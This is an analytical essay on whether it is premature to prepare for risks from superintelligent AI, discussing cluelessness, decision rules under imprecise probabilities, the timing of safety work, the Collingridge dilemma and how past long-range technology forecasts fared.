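The physicist David Deutsch follows Popper in distinguishing prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion drawn from a good explanation, such as the date of an eclipse, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. In a passage that the blogger Zender quotes, Deutsch says that when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens, no good explanation can predict the outcome or even its probability. He gives the example of people in 1900, who didn't consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely because they hadn't conceived of them at all.

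Deutsch's claim is a bigger problem for Bostrom's expected-value argument than Popper's is, because Deutsch's covers probabilities. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a date, but it does require a probability, or at least a change in one. If Deutsch is right, Evan Hubinger was prophesying when he put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and so is anyone who puts it at one in a million.

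Deutsch's rule is probably too strict. A drug company doesn't know whether a new compound will work, and the answer depends on knowledge that its trials have yet to create. But the company knows roughly what share of such compounds have succeeded, and it can sensibly use that share as a probability. Human-level AI has no obvious reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate the probability of a new one. Any estimate for it is therefore less trustworthy, though some estimates can still be better than others.

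### When the unknown effects cancel

Popper and Deutsch doubt that we can foresee what will happen. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman questioned whether we can tell if our actions do more good than harm. He was criticizing consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Most consequences of an act lie far in the future, and nobody can foresee them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) presents a version of his argument in which the foreseeable consequences of many acts are a tiny fraction of the total. Philosophers now use the word "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are good or bad.

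Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with a story. A priest named Max Tremmel said that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, had once saved another boy, whom Kühberger identified as Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Small acts can also have enormous effects. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of helping the old lady.

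Greaves points out that the number of people affected by an act grows with each generation, so its unforeseen effects do not fade over time. The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. If you flip a coin 10,000 times, winning a dollar for each head and losing a dollar for each tail, you will typically end up about $100 ahead or behind. The typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of flips, so the more unforeseen effects an act has, the further their total is likely to be from zero.

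The unforeseeable effects do cancel in expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories the same probability. Helping then has the higher expected value, because the old lady crosses safely. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

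Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule gives contradictory answers if we apply it everywhere. Suppose all you know about a book on a shelf is that its cover has a single colour. The chance of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false, but doctors who interpret medical trials also depend on some version of it, and she thinks nobody really wants to give that up. The rule clearly works in the old lady's case, with its exact mirror images.

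*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. By contrast, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, argues that we don't need a principle of indifference. It argues that saving a child is worth one life in expectation, and that our ignorance about the next thousand years gives us no reason against doing so.

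Simple cluelessness does not weaken the case for worrying about AI. An AI safety researcher's commute might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but there is no reason to think it more likely to do so than a dentist's commute.

### When they do not cancel

Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when we have real reasons to expect one act's long-run effects to be much better than another's, real reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives might increase the population, or might decrease it, because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. A larger population might damage the environment, but Mogensen adds that larger populations have produced more inventions. Nets from foreign donors might weaken the pressure on governments to run decent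 health services. None of these considerations is matched by an equally plausible opposite, so the principle of indifference does not let us treat them as canceling out.

Efforts to make AI safer fit this description fairly well. Research on controlling AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make powerful systems reliable enough to sell, which would bring in money and speed up their development. A country that slows its AI development might gain time to solve the problem, or it might let a less careful country build powerful systems first.

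Greaves and Mogensen both explore the idea that people in such a position should use imprecise probabilities, which are degrees of belief given as a range instead of a single number. Take an act that will turn out to be worth either +100 or −100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. All you can say about the probability of the good outcome, p, is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value is

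100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

which is −40 when p is 0.3 and +40 when p is 0.7. Some probabilities in your range favour acting and others favour doing nothing.

Mogensen defends the maximality rule for such cases, under which you should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in your range. Neither option in the example passes that test, so either is permissible. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the case of somebody who puts the probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, the rule again permits either option.

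But a wide range of probabilities doesn't always have this effect. In the table, the range stays at 0.3 to 0.7 and only the stakes change.

| Good outcome | Bad outcome | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Expected value at p = 0.7 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | −40 | +40 | none |
| +100 | −20 | +16 | +64 | act |
| +20 | −100 | −64 | −16 | don't act |

So a person can be very unsure whether an act will help and still have good reason to do it, if the possible harm is small enough. Most research probably belongs in the second row of the table, since a study that finds nothing does little harm. But someone who thinks safety research might greatly speed up a dangerous race would put it in the first row, and the calculation can't show they are wrong.

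Mogensen applies the rule to two real charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for around $4,500, according to a 2018 estimate. Almost everyone would say that the second charity does more good. But when Mogensen counts all the long-run effects, including tiny changes in the risk of human extinction, he concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either. He doesn't think projects aimed directly at extinction risk, including efforts to make people aware of dangers from AI, avoid the problem, because he sees no good evidence that they work.

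This conclusion is weaker support than it seems for the view that it is too early to worry about AI, because it can't show that money spent on superintelligence would do more good elsewhere. If we are clueless about the long-run effects of AI safety research, we are also clueless about the long-run effects of fighting malaria, reducing unemployment or regulating today's chatbots.

The maximality rule also has the odd result that it can permit you to turn down a certain gain. Mogensen describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the probability of the claim lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the rule permits you to turn down A and then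 B, giving up the $5. A government that considered each precaution against AI separately could make the same mistake if some precautions protected against the failure of others.

You could avoid all this by insisting on a single best guess. If your best guess for p is 0.55, the expected value in the first example is +10 and you should act. Greaves allows that this response may turn out to be correct. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that philosophers' reasons for requiring such precision don't succeed. That seems right when you have no more reason to say 0.55 than 0.45, because your decision then depends on a number you have more or less made up.

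### Tarsney's model of effects that don't last

Even if we know that an act would help, its benefits might disappear long before they added up to much. Tarsney (2023) tests this version of the worry in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million, according to a *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe and so make a lasting difference. But later events, which he calls exogenous nullifying events, could wipe out that difference. If people prevent extinction now but another disaster kills everyone in 2500, the benefit stops in 2500. The benefit would also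 stop if, after human extinction, another intelligent species would eventually have built an equally good civilization, since the world would then have recovered without our help.

In simplified form, the expected value of the research is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the amount by which the research lowers the chance of catastrophe, v(t) is the value of civilization in year t, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by year t. If civilization has the same value every year, the whole expression comes to p × v ÷ r.

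Suppose that eight billion people each enjoy one healthy year of life per year, and that r, the rate of nullifying events, is 0.1% a year. The difference then lasts for a thousand years on average, so preventing the catastrophe is worth 8 trillion healthy years. To match the 10,000 years from public health, the research needs to lower the risk by only about one in 800 million, or one in 80 million if nullifying events are ten times as common. The value of r matters far more if there is growth. If people spread through space at a steady speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time. If value grows in the same way, halving r makes the research sixteen times as valuable, compared with twice as valuable without growth.

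In a talk about the paper, Tarsney said that longtermism comes out "mostly robust", with the significant caveat that the result may depend heavily on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For example, suppose you think there is a 99% chance that r is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. Your expected duration is then about 10,000 years, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility you consider very unlikely. Someone who rejects the reasoning in Pascal's mugging may not want to rely on this either.

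Tarsney has a good answer to people who think that the effects of our actions fade away, especially in the case of extinction, which very little could undo. But his answer doesn't meet Mogensen's objection, because his model assumes that the million dollars lowers the risk. If we can't tell whether p is positive or negative, multiplying it by a long future only widens the range of possible answers.

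### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007), a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, criticizes how writers on the ethics of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and of improving human bodies and minds treat uncertainty about the future. He says that they begin with an "if", a technology that may one day be possible, and continue with a "then", a consequence that needs attention immediately. By the end of the sentence they have forgotten the "if". For example, it is legitimate to say that if doctors could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder.

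Extrapolation is one way that a possibility comes to be treated as a prediction. In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that the minutes treat exponential growth as if it were a law of nature. A simpler problem is that two measurements aren't enough to show which curve to use. If patients had kept gaining the same number of bits each year, they would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If their speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, they would have caught up with speech around 2013.

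Nordmann thinks this kind of speculation does harm because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that change patients' moods and movements. He contrasts speculative ethics with concern about global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. Doing so required no assumption about scientific breakthroughs.

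The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and have to give up some of their most important work. She thinks people should focus on what is most valuable, whether or not that involves speculation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

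Roache is right that a low probability isn't sufficient reason to ignore something. But her own standard, that people should concentrate on what is most valuable, is hard to apply because cluelessness puts in doubt whether they can know what that is. Nordmann offers a usable test. He says people can recognize a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether the imagined future is the justification for research that somebody is funding now. Superintelligence would have done poorly on that test in 2007, but it does much better in 2026, when Meta's Wang writes that it is arriving. Nordmann would want ethicists to question Wang's vision rather than assume it will come true, but he could hardly call it a distraction from current research.

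### If nobody knows, nobody can promise safety

An obvious reply to all these arguments is that if we can't know the long-run future, we can't know that it will be safe. Bostrom made this reply in a 2006 essay that Nordmann quotes. He wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false".

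The reply works well against Nordmann himself. He describes the future of enhancement as "unknown and unknowable", but he also makes forecasts about it when he calls the technologies improbable and says that brain implants for enhancement look "doomed from the start". Deutsch is more consistent. He told Harris in *Finding Our Way* that he thinks the outlook is positive, but that there is no guarantee that civilization or the human species will survive.

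A careful sceptic can answer that she has no opinion about superintelligence, just as most people have no opinion about whether there is life in some distant galaxy. She can choose to spend her time on something else without promising that we are safe. The number of conceivable disasters is unlimited, so people need a positive reason to prepare for one rather than another. "You can't rule it out" isn't such a reason, because it is true of all of them.

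This is a good answer to anyone who argues from ignorance alone, but Bostrom also gives reasons for his worry, such as the difficulty of stating a goal that a machine can't achieve in some disastrous way. These reasons may be weak, but they distinguish his worry from an arbitrary, made-up disaster, and there aren't equally good opposing reasons that cancel them out. A sceptic who thinks they are mistaken has to argue against them, as Thorstad does, and can't just claim that nobody knows.

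Her other answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants others to act. Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing it. He argues that people who want preparation for intelligent machines should have to produce evidence that the threat is real, as people who want action on global warming do. He compares Bostrom's reasoning with that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists can't prove evolution with absolute certainty. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there is overwhelming evidence for evolution but not for the claim that human-level AI won't exist in 2050. Mogensen admits that he can't prove that our probabilities should be as vague as he thinks, and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree.

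It makes more sense for the burden of proof, like the amount of understanding required, to depend on what somebody wants to do, so that a ban needs much stronger support than a research grant. But companies that build more powerful systems are acting too, and they expose other people to whatever risk there is. With new medicines, the burden is on the drug company to show that they are safe before selling them. Kaplan proposes that governments test and approve the more powerful new AI systems, which would put some of the burden on the people who build them.

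## When to start preparing for a problem of unknown date and form

Someone can accept that superintelligence might be dangerous and still think it is too early to work on the problem. Andrew Ng made this point in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that overpopulation and pollution might be killing people on Mars hundreds of years from now, but that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he adds that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" and that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to waste resources. He also says that nobody can predict the next breakthrough in AI, which is a reason to distrust any date for it, including one centuries away.

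The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argues that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start working on the problem at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed.

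The principle is right, but the asteroid example makes the decision look easier than it is. Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid know its path and the date of impact, and nobody knows anything comparable about AI. Preparing for AI is more like preparing before anyone has found a dangerous asteroid, when it makes sense to pay for telescopes but not to build a rocket to deflect a particular asteroid.

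Russell also thinks the Mars analogy is false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. Companies and governments, however, already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. The spending on AI shows that people are trying to build human-level AI, though not that it is close.

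Neither reply deals with Ng's complaint that he wouldn't know what to do. People planning a trip to Mars could design an air supply today, because they know what people need to breathe and what the Martian atmosphere contains. If nobody knows what a superintelligent machine would be like, people who start preparing early may waste their effort.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for waiting in more detail than Ng. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts from other broad technologies, such as energy and transport, which competing suppliers improved gradually while people dealt with most problems as they appeared. If AI develops the same way, a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to customers will soon notice and replace the scheduler. Firms and governments already have to guard against managers and generals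 who stop taking orders, and liability insurance can cover bystanders' losses.

Hanson therefore sees little point in planning how to control AI long before anyone has seen how it does tasks where losing control would matter. Controlling earlier systems has usually depended mainly on knowing such details. People who wait will also have more money to spend, since savings double in about 23 years at a real return of 3% a year.

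In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. Building a field to study nuclear war then would have been crazy, he says, because you only want a field just before you need to use it. He also worries that if people raise the alarm too early, the public will have learned to ignore them by the time the danger is real.

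The year 1000 is a convenient choice, because a field of nuclear strategy founded in 1940 would have been only five years early. Hanson says that work on a field should start when the time left roughly matches the time needed to build it, and he thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone who expects it within twenty years could accept his whole argument about fields and still conclude that it is time to build one.

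Hanson allows an exception if progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few huge jumps. Suppose we expect to wait 200 years on average for human-level AI, but it is equally likely to appear in any year. The chance is then 0.5% each year, and the chance that it appears within 20 years is

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%.

If preparing for human-level AI takes 20 years, there is almost a one in ten chance that it is already too late to start. That chance falls close to zero if progress is smooth and we can see that we are less than halfway there.

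He expects smooth progress because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, got faster and more efficient fairly steadily from about 1800. But his own account of human evolution gives some reason to doubt this. He thinks that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that a few modest improvements took our ancestors past a threshold at which they could accumulate culture. Those small improvements eventually gave humans power over every other species.

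Hanson recommends having some people work on the problem even before it is time to start preparing. Someone always has to ask whether that time has come, and only people who have thought about the problem can answer well. He suggested that a dozen people might be enough, or a hundred if their work also advanced subjects like decision theory.

Ng's current position depends less on how far away the danger is. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi that engineers made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that they are now doing the same for AI. Russell draws the opposite lesson in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, pointing out that nobody can sell an aeroplane until it meets the safety requirements. Both are right about aviation. But engineers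 could learn from crashes because even the worst one left almost everyone in the world alive, and Ng's method will work for AI only if its first serious failures are small enough to learn from.

### The case for starting early

The philosopher Toby Ord agrees with Hanson that people who work too early waste effort. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he calls this nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might discover that AI wasn't the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

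Other work is more valuable when people do it early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner it changes course the better. Someone who gets a degree early in her career has longer to use it. An hour spent persuading others to join could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, although Ord warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. He thought that early efforts to grow a movement or find it a better direction could plausibly be ten times as valuable as later ones. These are guesses, but they suggest that whether it is too early to start depends on the kind of work, and that the answer differs for recruiting and engineering.

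Some work also has to happen in a fixed order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have built the ninth. If learning to control AI takes ten two-year steps, each of which depends on the one before, a thousand extra researchers who arrive five years before the deadline can't finish in time. Ord is less certain about this consideration than the others. It isn't clear how many years ahead such research has to begin, and examples from business suggest a couple of years at most.

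Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that not knowing the date is a reason to do some of the specific research early. If AI comes soon, only the few people working now can help make it safe, whereas many more will have had time to contribute if it comes late. Extra work usually achieves more when little has been done before it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Under this assumption, one more researcher adds about ten times as much to a group of 10 as to a group of 100.

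He compares a little extra work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with a little extra work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = P × N × R

P is how likely early AI is compared with late AI. N is how well today's work fits the early problem compared with the late one. R is how many times more work the late problem will receive in total. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated all three, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On these estimates, work on early AI is about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely.

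Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, which favours the late problem. It multiplies P by the ratio of past work on the late problem to past work on the early one, for which the median estimate is 3. The result is 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He didn't want anyone to take these figures at face value, and the estimates varied enormously. In the first model, the result ranges from 0.12 with everybody's lowest estimates to 153 with their highest. The results show that an unlikely scenario can still deserve attention, but they don't establish which problem deserves more work.

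People may also neglect such work because they fear looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, then in 99 cases out of 100, those who prepared for it will seem to have wasted twenty years. Cotton-Barratt thought this fear probably discouraged too many people. The twenty years he considered end in 2035, and senior people at AI companies now say openly that superintelligence could arrive by then.

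He also mentions that unforeseen events can ruin long-term preparations, which is a problem for Hanson's advice to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, whose full title adds that "we should probably be spending more now", lists the FTX Foundation among the philanthropic organizations that are crucial to reducing AI risk. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation went bankrupt in November 2022, and the foundation never gave away the money it had planned to give later.

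### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British academic David Collingridge explained why it is hard to find the right moment to steer a technology, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes and traffic did to cities, many of them lived in places where they could hardly manage without a car.

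Waiting for details, as Hanson advises, therefore makes later changes harder. In the meantime, companies build data centres, customers come to rely on the product, and investors gain a reason to oppose change. Superintelligence could be an extreme case, because if Bostrom is right, nobody could correct its goals once it exists.

But the dilemma doesn't justify regulating early, because early regulators may worry about the wrong problem, as those who worried about dust from early cars did. A law can also become hard to change. If a government designs a licensing system around one kind of AI, companies with licences will want to keep that system after the technology has moved on. Collingridge advised looking for mistakes early and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

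### A simple model of when to start

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It is worth starting now if

p × q × d × V > C.

Here p is the chance that the problem is real and the warning comes too late to prepare, q is the chance that early work fits the real problem, and d is the share of the loss that such work would avert if it fits. V is the size of the loss, and C is the extra cost of starting now instead of waiting.

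Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.05 and d is 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so it is worth spending up to 0.1% of V, even though there is only a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05) that the early work is both needed and relevant.

A sceptic would choose a much lower p. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the problem is real, and a 20% chance of a late warning if it is, then p is 0.002 and the most she should spend is 0.001% of V. Even if V includes only the people alive today, that amount is worth 80,000 lives.

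People who say it is too early to worry are right that poor understanding lowers q, because if you don't know what a machine will be like, you will probably prepare for the wrong one. But poor understanding can also raise p, because you are less likely to recognize a warning. The table keeps d at 0.1 and varies p and q.

| How well people understand the problem | p | q | Most it is worth spending |
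|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1% of V |
| Poorly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1% of V |
| Poorly, but a timely warning is likely | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01% of V |
| Hardly at all | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.02% of V |

In the first two rows, the lower q and the higher p cancel exactly, so it is worth spending just as much on the poorly understood problem as on the other one. Knowing only that a problem is poorly understood therefore doesn't tell us whether to wait. Extreme ignorance is different, because q can fall to zero and p can't rise above 1 to make up for it. Hanson is therefore right about the year 1000, when nobody could have done anything about nuclear war, however late the warning was going to come.

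The model assumes that early work that doesn't fit the problem wastes money but does no other harm. If the work might speed up a race to build AI, or use up the public's patience with warnings, the expected harm should be included in C. Someone who can't tell how large that harm is is back in what Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

### Whether a warning would come in time

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He thinks waiting for certainty would mean waiting too long, because he expects the most basic disagreements about AI's future and safety to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, p is high. But lasting disagreement also keeps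 q low, because researchers who can't agree on what the danger is will prepare for different dangers.

A timely warning is useless if nobody acts on it. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman writes that Russell told him the head of one AI company expects governments to do nothing until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considers this the best case. That is one unnamed person's opinion at third hand, and Gilman also describes a case in which a government acted before any such disaster. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because tests had shown alarming cyberattack capabilities. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

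People can also gain time by delaying the technology. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", as NDTV's *Negative Forces* reported. Russell compares this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would prefer a barrier, a rule that no company could release a system until it had shown that the system had certain safety properties. The rule would apply whenever such a system was ready, so nobody would need to forecast a date, but somebody would have to work out beforehand how to test for those properties.

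### Work that is likely to stay useful

The best protection against a low q is work that doesn't depend on what form the machine takes. Ord recommends building up resources that people can redirect later, such as money, political influence and supporters. Independent experts in government, whom even Kaplan wants, are a good example, because they can examine whatever systems companies build.

Research into whether the danger is real also keeps its value, since finding that it isn't would free people to work on something else. Better ways of testing and monitoring AI systems keep their value too. They resemble the telescopes in the asteroid example, and they can also lower p by making people more likely to notice a problem in time.

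Early work on safety mechanisms for a particular design is much more likely to be wasted. In 2019 Russell wanted researchers to replace what he called the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. Today's language models learn mostly from huge amounts of text and are then trained on ratings and graded tasks, so much of any 2019 work on writing better objectives by hand wouldn't apply to them. Research on how machines come to pursue something other than what their makers intended would have been more useful, because that can happen with either kind of machine.

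Researchers can also raise q by studying systems that already exist. This largely meets Hanson's demand for concrete detail, which was much harder to meet in 2014. Ord advised leaving most research on specific risks to later decades because surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects human-level AI within ten years should want much of that research done now.

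## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Ord's and Hanson's advice on when to start relies on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. If nobody understands the long-run future of technology, as the prematurity argument claims, neither man should trust such forecasts. Popper and Deutsch defended a similar claim on theoretical grounds. The claim can also be tested, because many forecasts made decades ago can now be checked against what happened.

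### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists scored the list.

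Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Albright assessed 100 forecasts. Eight judges separately rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 were accurate by this standard. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields.

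It is hard to say whether 45 out of 100 is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same list. It would be impressive if the forecasts were bold, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more to come true. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases.

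Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener must have thought each innovation on their main list was more than 83% likely, so "a great likelihood" couldn't mean a probability as low as 65%. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they call even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", and odds of five to one are a probability of 5/6, or 83%. If this is right, they expected at least 83 successes and got 45. Ordinary people do better on difficult general knowledge questions, where they are right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations is difficult to read as anything other than a set of predictions.

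### Military technology in 2020

A more recent study found forecasters to be much more accurate. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an American army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists each scored the forecasts within their expertise from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A forecast scored 1 if somebody in any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally.

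The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to forecast. The 38 forecasts about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright attributes his result to the fact that people in 1967 could already see computers and communication getting steadily better and cheaper. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are "far from obvious".

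Kott and Perconti conclude that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable", which contradicts the first premise of the prematurity argument. Their evidence shows that informed people in the 1990s had a good idea of what engineers would be able to build. But scoring well in this study was easier than foreseeing the future of war. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to judge, and they didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. Someone who correctly predicted ten kinds of sensor in 1970 but never thought of the internet would get a perfect score. They call leaving out unpredicted technologies a profound limitation, and they consider failures to predict a technology just as serious as false predictions.

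The sources also contradicted each other. One predicted that a gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun, while another predicted that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. The average measures how good the whole collection was, but it wouldn't have helped a general in 1999 choose between conflicting predictions.

### What counts as being right

Other studies have found much lower accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were successful, compared with 38 to 39% of those with shorter horizons. But Fye and colleagues used a much stricter test. Each forecast named a year, and the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti would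 have accepted any date up to the deadline.

Parente and Anderson-Parente looked at 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981 a group of forecasters had predicted that nine of them would happen within 30 years and nine would not. The forecasters were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%, though someone tossing a coin for each one would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Test | Result |
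|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 | 33 years | Judges said it had materialized | about 45% right |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s | 20–30 years | A working system existed | average score 0.76 |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care, from 1981 | 30 years | It happened or didn't, as predicted | 72% right |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a stated year | 11 years or more | It happened close to that year | 14% right |

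The differences may arise because people are fairly good at predicting what engineers will eventually build but bad at predicting when, rather than because some forecasters were much better than others.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed all four studies for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the real figure of about 6.1 billion. But a 1964 forecast said that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. A program that plays chess better than any human might also count, in which case the forecast came true in 1997.

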